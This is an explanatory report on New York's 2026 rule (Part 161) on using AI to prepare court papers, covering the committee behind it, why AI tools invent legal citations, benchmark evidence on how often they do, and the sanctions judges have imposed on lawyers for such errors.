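# AI in New York Court Filings: The Advisory Committee's 2026 Report and the Rule That Followed

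## The committee and its report of January 2026

On January 8, 2026, the New York state courts published the first annual report of their Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts, which had spent most of two years studying what AI means for the courts. American courts were then taking very different approaches to lawyers, and people without lawyers, who use AI to write the documents they file. The committee's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) recommended that courts neither forbid the practice nor require anyone to disclose it when filing. The committee reasoned that whoever signs a court paper is already responsible for its contents, whatever software helped to write it. Joseph A. Zayas, the Chief Administrative Judge, who runs the state court system day to day, adopted the proposal on March 25, 2026. It took effect on June 1, 2026,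 as Part 161 of the court system's rules.

A court paper here means a brief, memorandum, affidavit, pleading or similar document that a lawyer or party prepares for submission to a court, but not evidence. Generative AI is software that learns from large bodies of material and produces text or other content in response to a request. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, quotation or citation produced by an AI tool, such as a citation to a court decision that does not exist. The committee said in a footnote that "confabulation" was more accurate, since the programs fill gaps by fabrication, but it kept "hallucination" because it is the commonly used term. Courts had been receiving papers containing invented material, and according to the committee, many New York judges wanted guidance on how to respond.

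When the committee advised against a ban on AI in court papers, New York had no statewide rule specifically on the subject, and lawyers were already using the tools. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) and Keckley (2026), in *NY Courts Open To Attys Using AI To Prep Filings*, reported the recommendation accurately, but the coverage could leave the impression that the state had lifted a restriction. A few individual judges had set their own requirements; the committee cited four of them, along with the protocols of one county's Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and estates. The committee was concerned that, with nothing in place statewide, judges would keep writing inconsistent rules for their own courtrooms, as had already happened to some extent in the federal courts.

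### Who makes rules for the state courts

New York's state courts, together called the Unified Court System, have more than one rule-maker. The Chief Administrative Judge issues administrative rules for the whole system, called the Rules of the Chief Administrator. For a rule like Part 161, he acts with the Administrative Board of the Courts, which consists of the state's Chief Judge and the presiding justices of the four departments of the Appellate Division, the middle tier of New York's courts. In the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), Zayas added Part 161 under the powers of his office and "with the advice and consent" of the Board.

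The Appellate Division changes the Rules of Professional Conduct, the ethics code for lawyers, by joint order, and the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, changes some court rules by its own order. The Office of Court Administration, the court system's administrative arm, keeps a public list of proposed rules of all these kinds. If the committee had wanted to add an AI duty to the ethics code, Zayas could not have adopted it by his own administrative order.

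Individual judges, at the bottom of the structure, may set rules for the cases they hear. These are called part rules because a New York judge's courtroom is called a part. The committee accepted that judges have inherent authority over the conduct of the people who appear before them, and it looked for an approach that would respect judicial independence. Part 161 therefore combines a statement of statewide policy with a model part rule that judges may choose to adopt.

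The committee may examine how judges, staff, lawyers and litigants use AI, collect information, and recommend protections, including legislation. It cannot bind a judge or penalize a lawyer. The Chief Administrative Judge appoints every member for a two-year term, can remove any of them at will, and can change their proposals. The committee drafted a rule on generative AI, but Chief Administrative Judge Zayas changed it to cover AI tools more broadly before signing it.

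### The committee

Zayas created the committee in April 2024 and announced it in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Joseph A. Zayas Names Advisory Panel* (2024). Court filings were a small part of its original charge. The first list of topics ranged from training for judges to the authenticity of AI-made evidence, and included lawyers' use of AI mainly under current practice and ethics.

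The committee has three co-chairs. Angela Iannacci is a justice of the Appellate Division in the Second Department, which hears appeals from an area with about half the state's population. Stuart Levi is a technology partner at the law firm Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom. Jason Schultz teaches at New York University School of Law, where he directs a clinic on technology law and policy. He previously worked on innovation policy at the White House.

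The order establishing the committee calls for at least 25 members besides the co-chairs, and by the end of 2025 the committee had more than 40 in all. Well over half were judges or employees of the court system. The rest included the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, two state legislators who work on technology, practicing lawyers and academics. Two members' outside work relates directly to what the committee produced. Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, co-wrote a 2023 article questioning whether courts need disclosure and certification rules for AI, and the committee cited it when criticizing the patchwork of federal rules. Bruce Jackson is an associate general counsel at Microsoft, whose Copilot Chat is one of the AI tools the court system has approved for its staff. However, he sat on the subcommittee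 on bias, and a different subcommittee drafted the staff policy.

The co-chairs divided the work among six subcommittees. One studies how AI could help people who struggle to use the courts, another the risk of bias, and others the running of the court system, AI-made evidence, and the training and ethics of judges and lawyers. The sixth, on generative AI in legal practice and dispute resolution, did much of the groundwork on court papers, surveying AI filing rules around the country and helping to draft the proposal. It was led by Paul Gupta, a co-chair of the technology committee in the state bar association's dispute resolution section. In August 2025 its list had six people, including an adviser from the American Arbitration Association.

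The full committee first heard from outside speakers, among them Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, and watched demonstrations of AI tools for lawyers and courts. It then singled out two matters as urgent, the courts' own use of AI and the use of AI in papers that people file. The committee reasoned that judges, court staff, lawyers and litigants were all using AI already, sometimes because software makers had built it into ordinary applications.

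### The report and the path to a rule

The report is dated December 2025, but the court system released it in January 2026. The report proper takes up the first 24 of its 154 pages, and nine appendices make up the rest. It discusses the filing proposal in about three pages and includes the draft rule and a supporting memorandum in an appendix. The New York State Unified Court System's press release, *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026), lists the proposal third among the highlights, describes it as a model rule requiring conscientious use, and mentions neither bans nor disclosure, while reporters focused on the proposal's permissive part.

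Much of the rest of the report concerns the courts' own operations. The committee described a planned pilot in Nassau County Family Court, where AI would help people without lawyers complete intake forms. It also described trials of four AI-assisted legal research products by nearly 100 judges, court lawyers and librarians. It judged the risk of bias greatest in criminal cases, where an AI tool might influence bail or a sentence. On evidence, the responsible subcommittee wanted parties to disclose early whenever they intend to introduce material that AI has generated or enhanced, which is nearly the opposite of the committee's position on briefs. The committee explained that AI can affect whether evidence is authentic or admissible, a problem that does not arise in the same way for a lawyer's argument.

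The filing proposal was already well advanced when the report came out, and it followed a narrower one. On June 11, 2025, the Office of Court Administration had invited comment on a generative AI rule for only the Commercial Division, the branch of the state's main trial court that hears business disputes. The committee advised against adopting that rule, mainly because it thought any such rule should apply throughout the court system. The Office lists no adoption of the rule, although it records the outcome of most other proposals from the same month.

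The committee's three co-chairs sent their own proposal to the Administrative Board in a memorandum dated October 24, 2025. The Board approved it for public comment from November 17 to December 29. The report was published ten days after the deadline, so lawyers who first read of the idea in the January news could no longer comment on it. Zayas signed the order on March 25, more than two months before the rule took effect on June 1. The next day, in a notice posted by the New York State Bar Association, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) told the state's lawyers that the new rule permits AI tools and does not require disclosure.

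The October memorandum had also called for educational guidelines, one set for lawyers and another for people who represent themselves. The committee issued the first, a guide for attorneys on the risks of preparing court papers with AI, on October 26, 2026, according to *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service.

### The separate policy for judges and court staff

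Part 161 applies to lawyers and parties. The committee also produced an interim policy for people who work for the courts, which is easy to confuse with Part 161 because the two emerged within weeks of each other. Zayas announced the policy on October 10, 2025, in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). The seven-page policy took effect immediately, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025). It covers all judges and other court employees when they use court-owned devices or do court work on their own devices.

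The policy is much stricter than Part 161. Judges and staff may use only the generative AI products on an approved list, and only after completing a training course. The first list included a non-public version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT. Approval means a product is technically safe, but a supervisor may still forbid it for a particular task. Users must check all output for accuracy and bias. The committee also warned in the policy that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal research and writing.

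The policy defines a private model as one that the court system controls and that shares no data with a public model. Users may not enter confidential, private or privileged information into any other model. They also may not upload any document filed in a court to such a model, even if the document is public, because a judge may later seal the case record, and by then a public AI system may have permanently absorbed the document.

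A court system can impose this sort of control on its own workforce because it supplies many of the devices and can require the training. It has no comparable control over the software in a private law office, let alone on the phone of a tenant fighting an eviction. That difference helps explain why the committee could propose a list of permitted tools for judges but not for the lawyers who appear before them.

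The court system called the policy the first of its kind, but PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025), relying on Reuters, reported that at least four other states (California, Delaware, Illinois and Arizona) had adopted similar guidelines within the previous year.

The committee described the interim policy as open to continual revision, but there is no sign so far that the court system has replaced it. *AI and the Courts*, an article the state bar association (NYSBA) published after the adoption of Part 161, still treats the October 2025 policy as current. The list of approved products is the part most likely to have changed, since the committee expected regular updates and had already suggested reconsidering ChatGPT once Copilot Chat was available to everyone.

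Pressure for a firmer rule has since come from the legislature. In November 2026 the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) described a bill by State Senator Michelle Hinchey that would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their decisions. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reported on what appears to be the same bill but emphasized discipline for judges who use AI recklessly. Hinchey's prohibition would go into the state's Judiciary Law, so court administrators could not rewrite it at will, as they can the interim policy.

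## Why AI tools produce false citations, and how often

The committee expected most filers to check their papers willingly once they knew that generative AI makes things up. An invented case is hard to notice without checking, because it looks just like a real one.

### How a model comes to invent a case

The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts explained in its annual report that a chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the most likely next word. The model writes a legal citation the same way it writes a thank-you note.

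American case citations follow a rigid format: the names of the parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page number, the court and the year. If a lawyer asks a model for a decision holding that a landlord must repair a boiler within a week, the model starts to write a citation because one usually follows a statement of that kind in legal writing. It produces party names that suit a housing dispute, a series that suits the court, and a volume and page in the normal range. Each piece is likely, given the pieces before it. Unless the software includes a search tool, the model does not look the case up.

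The method works well for famous decisions. So many texts mention *Brown v. Board of Education* that the likeliest citation is also the correct one. An obscure ruling may appear in the training text once or never, and the model then fills in the format with details that merely fit. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". A real decision does begin on page 348 of that volume, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

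When models working from memory can't produce the right citation, they seldom decline to answer. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models on requests for case authorities without giving them a database. Even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at retrieving or completing citations. On the tasks that depended most on retrieval, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time, typically naming a specific but wrong authority. This test is harder than drafting a brief, where a model can use well-known cases.

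### Three kinds of false citation

An invented case is the best-known error. In a Nevada federal case that Liu and colleagues describe, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A search for it in a legal database will find nothing. Looking up a citation like the one in the grand jury example also reveals the error, because the search brings up a case with a different name.

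An invented quotation from a real case is harder to catch. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed a sentence to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, but the decision does not contain it. A lookup confirms that the case exists, but to find the error, someone has to open the decision and search for the words.

The third error is to cite a real case for a point it does not support. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a person suing for defamation must show, but the decision contains no such rule. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that such a citation will pass a check in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a decision is still good law. A quick skim of the case may also seem to confirm the citation, because the case often concerns a related area. A reader can be sure only by reading the decision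 and checking that it supports the claim.

Courts may be seeing more of these subtler errors. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Software also has trouble catching them. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% of them overall, but only 53% of the wrong page references. It also raised many false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a case supports a proposition. On the hard examples, recall (the share of relevant instances that a model picked out) was between 37% and 61%. The models were given the citation, so they did not have to find the case.

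### What a legal database adds

Makers of legal research tools try to keep models from making things up by using retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The software searches a database of decisions and statutes for documents that match the question, then passes text from them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from both. Magesh, Surani and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). If asked when a court decided an obscure case, the model can copy the year from the retrieved text instead of producing a likely one.

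This makes wholly invented cases much rarer, but errors can occur at both steps. The search may return the wrong documents. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case by a different judge, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the names were similar. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept.

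Even when the model retrieves the right document, it may misread it. A court opinion recites the losing side's arguments, describes rulings it goes on to reverse, and discusses law that other courts have since overruled. Westlaw's AI tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer, it reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. The researchers judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and faulty reasoning to 61% of Westlaw's.

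*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) provides more recent evidence from Canadian case law. In one part of the test, the model worked from documents already known to be relevant. The researchers examined 25 of its claims that those documents did not support and found that about 58% were hallucinations, including misapplied legal tests and statements credited to the wrong document. The rest were legitimate context or concluding remarks. The sample is small, but it shows that better search would not remove every error.

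### The tests of 2024

The committee took its figures on legal research tools from the same study by Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on the tools' answers. Eighty questions covered general legal research, including bar exam problems; 70 involved differences between courts or recent changes in the law; 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 contained a false assumption. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They also tested GPT-4, without a database, for comparison.

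The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly supported. They counted refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

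The researchers graded whole answers, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer, so the Westlaw figure does not mean that a third of its citations were fake. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging about 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake. Most of the examples the researchers print describe real authorities incorrectly. They deliberately chose hard questions, and they cautioned that their rates were not estimates for everyday use.

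The court system ran its own trial of four research products in the summer of 2024, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel. Nearly 100 participants completed a survey afterward, and most supported buying the Lexis and Westlaw products. They agreed that the tools were occasionally wrong, but thought the time saved on preliminary work, such as finding sources and drafting a first memo, would probably outweigh the time spent on corrections. The Lexis product later passed a security review, but the Westlaw product, which did not run on a secure government cloud, did not pass. Thomson Reuters expected to fix this by about the end of 2025.

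The trial measured users' opinions, and the committee reported no error rate from it. Users who found the tools "occasionally" wrong may have asked easier questions than the Stanford team did, or they may have missed some errors. Both groups tested products that have since changed. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the Stanford team finished testing the first.

### What newer tests show

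Writers still quote the 2024 results in the present tense. For instance, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the hallucination rate of retrieval-based legal research systems at 17% to 33%. Those figures may not describe the current products.

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared AI with lawyers on legal research. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT were all at least as accurate as the lawyers. The biggest vendors did not take part, according to the title of Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*.

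Liu and colleagues provide the clearest series on invented cases alone. They gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched around 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

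How often a model invents citations depends heavily on whether it searches for sources. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test on Thai statutes, gave models a search tool, and all 13 proprietary models invented sections at rates of zero or close to it. Some small open models that rarely or never used the tool invented about a fifth of the sections they cited. Thai statutes differ from American case law, but the mechanism is the same.

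*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more than whether cited cases exist. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 questions on American law, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. An answer passed only if it contained every point and its cited sources were verified. The best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. By November 5, 2026, the top score on the benchmark's Vals AI leaderboard was 55.77%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Most failures were omissions or legal mistakes. Across the original 13 models, 4.3% of answers made every required point but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed.

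The newest models can be very reliable when they work from documents they are given. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* sets 120 legal tasks and checks the results against the source files. Several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about three per hundred tasks. Other leading models did far worse. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 0.75 at its highest setting, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 1.68. The benchmark does not measure whether a model cites real cases.

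In its report, the committee wrote that AI programs cannot tell a real case citation from a fictitious one. That is broadly right for a model working from memory, but a model with a case-law search tool can look the citation up. The committee concluded that general-purpose programs therefore cannot understand judicial reasoning well enough for sophisticated legal analysis. This was already doubtful when the report came out, two months after ChatGPT had matched lawyers in the Vals comparison. The 2026 results contradict it, because general-purpose models now give complete answers to more than half of a set of questions that attorneys designed to require legal reasoning.

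The evidence better supports the committee's advice to verify everything. Even the leading model omits or gets wrong something essential in over 40% of its answers on that benchmark. Drozdov and colleagues also found that models do worse when they must reconcile conflicting authorities, with an average pass rate across models of 20.4% on such questions, compared with 29.9% on the rest.

None of these newer tests covers the current Lexis and Westlaw assistants, which many lawyers are likely to use. Problems with these assistants have continued, at least among people who do not check the output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

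### Small error rates in a long brief

A low error rate per citation can still leave false citations in many briefs. Suppose a brief cites 25 authorities, and each has a 2% chance of being invented. The chance that all 25 are real is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so about 40% of such briefs contain at least one invented authority. If the lawyer catches 95% of the invented authorities, the chance per citation falls to 0.1%, and about 2.5% of briefs (one in 40) still contain one.

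By the same calculation, the measured ChatGPT rates imply that about 27% of unchecked briefs would contain a false citation with the best GPT-4o release, and 82% with GPT-5.1. Citing more authorities also raises the risk. If a model halves its error rate to 1% but cites 50 cases, the lawyer faces almost exactly the same risk as with the 2% model.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. They probably cluster, since a model that invents one case on an obscure point may well invent several. The invented cases would then be concentrated in fewer briefs. The calculation also leaves out false quotations and misdescribed cases, which a simple lookup would not catch.

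### Counting the court decisions

The most widely quoted count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. It covers court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other hallucinated content. Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases from dozens of countries. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

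The total has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. But the quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter, which was unfinished when Robert wrote. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem overall.

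Some of that decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* reported that a public tracker, apparently his, listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, over 200 more than Bloomberg Government had reported at the end of 2025. Charlotin has evidently kept adding older cases, so the latest quarters are probably the least complete.

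Other counts use different rules. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases for the United Kingdom in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 filings by combining their own research with other collections, including Charlotin's.

Charlotin's count misses any false citation that no one noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision. It may also rise simply because judges have learned to look for false citations. Nobody knows how many court papers people prepare with AI, so the count cannot show what share of them contain a false citation.

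## What a signature on a court paper certifies

The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts relied on a responsibility that signers already had under two sets of rules in force long before ChatGPT: Part 130 of the Rules of the Chief Administrator and, for lawyers, the Rules of Professional Conduct. Part 130 lets judges penalize frivolous conduct in civil cases and attaches a certification to every signature. The committee called the resulting duty to check a paper before submitting it "unquestionably applicable" to papers prepared with generative AI. Henry (2025) explained in *The More Things Change, The More They Stay The Same* that the committee presented its proposal in the supporting memorandum as an application of that duty, not a new one.

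### Part 130

Section 130-1.1a requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper they serve or file. Under the current text in the New York State Unified Court System's *Part 130. Costs And Sanctions*, the signer certifies that the paper and its contentions are not frivolous. The signer does so only "to the best of that person's knowledge, information and belief", after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so the signature does not guarantee that everything in the paper is true.

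The signer does not need to add any special words. In *QPI-XXV, LLC v. Lame* (2013), a tenant signed motion papers without a statement about frivolousness, and the court noted that no rule required one. According to the Appellate Division, Second Department's *Complying with the Signing Requirement of 22 NYCRR 130-1.1-a*, the signature itself is the certification, and the signing requirement covers civil appeals and most Family Court proceedings.

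Section 130-1.1 defines three kinds of frivolous conduct. The first is conduct that is "completely without merit in law" and that no reasonable argument for extending or changing the law could support. The second is conduct meant mainly to delay the case, or to harass or maliciously injure someone. The third is conduct that "asserts material factual statements that are false", and its definition does not require that the person knew they were false. The judge must still consider how much time the person had to investigate, and whether the person carried on after the lack of any basis was apparent, "should have been apparent", or had been pointed out. A judge can therefore penalize a careless filer who never realized anything was wrong.

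The judge may act at the other side's request or on their own initiative, but must give the person a chance to be heard and must explain any penalty in writing. The lawyer, the client or both may have to pay. The lawyer's firm may also have to pay, as may a government agency or legal aid society that employs the lawyer. Payments for costs reimburse the other side for the expenses and legal fees that the conduct caused. Financial sanctions go to the state's Lawyers' Fund for Client Protection if a lawyer pays them, and to the state tax department if a party does.

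The $10,000 ceiling applies to sanctions, not costs, and covers "any single occurrence of frivolous conduct". Until March 1, 1998, $10,000 was the maximum for an entire case. Simon (1998) wrote in *Stiffer Sanctions for Frivolous Litigation Conduct* that the amendments, which raised the ceiling and added the signature requirement, meant that in effect "the sky is now the limit." Part 130 does not define an occurrence, so its text leaves open whether a brief with ten invented cases counts as one or ten.

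These penalties are discretionary and apply only in civil cases. Part 130 also excludes town and village courts, small claims, and some Family Court proceedings, such as juvenile delinquency cases.

### What the ethics rules add

Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of fact or law to a court. It also forbids knowingly failing to correct a false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer made earlier. The New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) defines knowing as having "actual knowledge of the fact in question", although knowledge "may be inferred from circumstances."

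A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case, believing it to be real, has not yet broken Rule 3.3. If the opposing lawyer then shows that the case does not exist, the first lawyer knows it too and must correct the statement. Keeping quiet would violate the rule. Pleading ignorance may not work if the lawyer had already been caught doing the same thing, since others can infer knowledge from that history.

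Rule 3.1, the ethics code's ban on frivolous litigation, uses much of the same wording as Part 130 but adds "knowingly" to the clause on false factual statements. A false statement made carelessly can therefore be frivolous under Part 130 but not under Rule 3.1.

In its report, the committee described these duties more strictly than the rules do, because it left out both qualifications. It wrote that a signer certifies that a paper contains no false material factual statements or frivolous arguments, without mentioning reasonable inquiry, and that Rule 3.3 prohibits false statements, without mentioning knowledge. The adopted model rule, as LexBlog (2026) reproduces it, also omits reasonable inquiry when it describes what a signature certifies "under existing authority".

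Other professional duties cover carelessness better than Rule 3.3 does. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and the bar association's comment on it advises lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of the technology they use. The comments are only guidance, because the Appellate Division adopted the rules without them. Still, a lawyer who relies on a chatbot without knowing that it can invent cases would have trouble meeting Rule 1.1's standard.

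Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require law firms to supervise their lawyers and other staff. A partner is responsible for a subordinate's violation if the partner "should have known" of it in time to prevent or limit the harm. If a junior lawyer unwittingly files an invented case, there may be no Rule 3.3 violation for the partner to answer for, but the firm may still have failed in its own duty to supervise. Some lawyers also treat the AI tool itself, by analogy, as a nonlawyer assistant under Rule 5.3. The rule's comments give secretaries, investigators and outside services such as online document storage as examples.

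### Discipline and sanctions

A judge imposes a sanction for conduct in a particular case, while the Appellate Division and its grievance committees handle discipline, which concerns a lawyer's fitness to practice. The Attorney Grievance Committee for the First Judicial Department, which covers Manhattan and the Bronx, processed 6,463 matters in 2024. After an investigation, its volunteer members decide whether to send the lawyer a private letter or bring a disciplinary proceeding, which can end in suspension or disbarment.

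The Attorney Grievance Committee for the Third Judicial Department issues two types of private letter, according to its *Dispositions Issued By The Attorney Grievance Committee*. An admonition is for misconduct that does not warrant public discipline, and a letter of advisement is for conduct that merely requires comment. Because both are private, public records cannot show how often lawyers have received one over false citations.

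A lawyer can face both court sanctions and professional discipline for the same brief. In June 2026, the Second Department imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm and noted that the grievance committee might also review the matter (Loudon, 2026). A self-represented litigant has no law license and can face only sanctions.

### Matter of Samuel

The committee cited two decisions in which New York judges had already applied these duties to AI. The earlier one is *Matter of Samuel* (2024), decided by Bernard Graham of the Surrogate's Court in Brooklyn. Leopold Osborne wanted the court to reject a will that Phylliscita Samuel had signed in 2014, and in March 2020 he asked for a ruling without a trial. More than three years later, his lawyer had still not replied to the other side's arguments, and the court gave the lawyer a final opportunity. On October 11, 2023, the lawyer asked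 for another week. The other side objected, and he then emailed a reply at 2:20 p.m., forty minutes before a court conference.

A week later, the opposing lawyer told the court that the reply appeared to contain fake case law produced by AI. Osborne's lawyer never responded to the allegation. Graham found that five of the six cases in the reply were erroneous or nonexistent, and he did not wait for proof that AI was the source. The lawyer's failure to check troubled him more than the use of AI, since a Lexis search would have exposed the problem in seconds. The lawyer had even included an express certification in the language of Part 130, affirmed under penalty of perjury.

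Graham held that the conduct was frivolous because the reply contained false "material factual statements" about case law and court holdings. He struck the reply from the record, although Part 130 mentions striking only for unsigned papers. He also ordered the lawyer to appear on January 30, 2024, to address financial sanctions, but did not set an amount in the decision. Osborne's request for a ruling failed on its merits, and the dispute over the will went to trial.

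### Ader v. Ader

The second decision is Justice Joel Cohen's *Ader v Ader* (2025), from the Supreme Court in Manhattan, a trial court despite its name. Richard Ader had guaranteed a $13 million loan to his son Jason, secured by Jason's townhouse. After Richard died and Jason defaulted, Richard's widow sued on behalf of the estate to recover its losses, and won. Jason's lawyer had opposed her with a brief that contained an invented citation and invented quotations.

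When the widow's lawyers pointed this out, he said he had accidentally put quotation marks around paraphrases. Cohen did not believe him, because the supposed paraphrases contained square brackets and notes such as "citation omitted", which nobody would put in a paraphrase. The lawyer promised to make every effort to keep it from happening again. The widow then asked for sanctions, and his brief opposing them had more than twice as many errors as the first. It cited four cases that do not exist, attributed seven quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and cited three authorities for points they do not support.

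In the same brief, the lawyer "vehemently" denied using "unvetted AI" and complained that his opponent had no forensic proof. At a hearing in September 2025, he first maintained that the cases were not fabricated, then conceded under questioning that he had used AI. He said he had checked that the cases existed but not every quotation, relying instead on assurances from lawyers he had brought in to help. He had spotted at least one false citation in the draft and told his team to remove it, but it was still there when he signed.

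Cohen found the conduct frivolous and said that a lawyer's duty of candor "cannot be delegated to a software program." He ordered the lawyer and his clients together to pay the estate's legal costs for the sanctions motion and for dealing with the false material in the earlier brief, with the amount to be set later. He also had the decision sent to disciplinary authorities in New York and New Jersey.

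A violation of Rule 3.3 requires knowledge, and the lawyer had argued that nobody had shown he knew any citation was false. Cohen quoted that rule but imposed the penalty under Part 130, so he did not have to decide what the lawyer knew. He left possible ethics violations to the disciplinary bodies.

### How far the existing rules reach

The courts in Graham and Cohen both dealt with false citations without any rule on AI, which supports the committee's argument. But neither decision binds other judges, and the committee had no New York appellate ruling to cite. The first such ruling came in January 2026, when an appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000, according to an excerpt from the decision in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

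In *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, Paykin (2026) criticizes a bill that would require disclosure of AI use and argues more fully that existing law is enough. He points out that courts have repeatedly punished lawyers for citing invented cases without needing a new statute. In the federal case *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, six cases invented by ChatGPT led to a $5,000 penalty in 2023. The state statutes he lists add less to his argument than he suggests. Section 487 of the Judiciary Law provides for triple damages and criminal liability when a lawyer deceives a court, but it requires intent, so it doesn't cover a lawyer who was merely careless. Another statute on his list covers failures to give information to the other side and has little to do with whether a brief is accurate.

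The argument is convincing for invented cases in civil litigation. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in moments, so a filer who doesn't do so can hardly claim to have made a reasonable inquiry. The signature covers the contents of the paper however they got there, so whether the filer knew that the software used AI makes no difference.

One weakness of Part 130 is that it covers false "factual" statements, whereas Rule 3.3 covers false statements of "fact or law". Graham treated a false description of a court's holding as a factual statement, but another judge could call it a statement of law. The conduct would then have to meet a different definition, such as "completely without merit in law", which fits poorly if the citation is fake but the legal point is right. That was arguably true of some of the invented quotations in *Ader*. Cohen considered them no less frivolous,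 because lawyers and judges have little reason to doubt a case cited for an uncontroversial point, and a fake one might end up in a court decision. In May 2026 the Second Department treated the failure to verify AI citations as the frivolous conduct itself, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Father, Pro Se, Drafted His Appellate Brief with GenAI* (2026). Under that approach, it matters less whether the false statement was one of fact or law.

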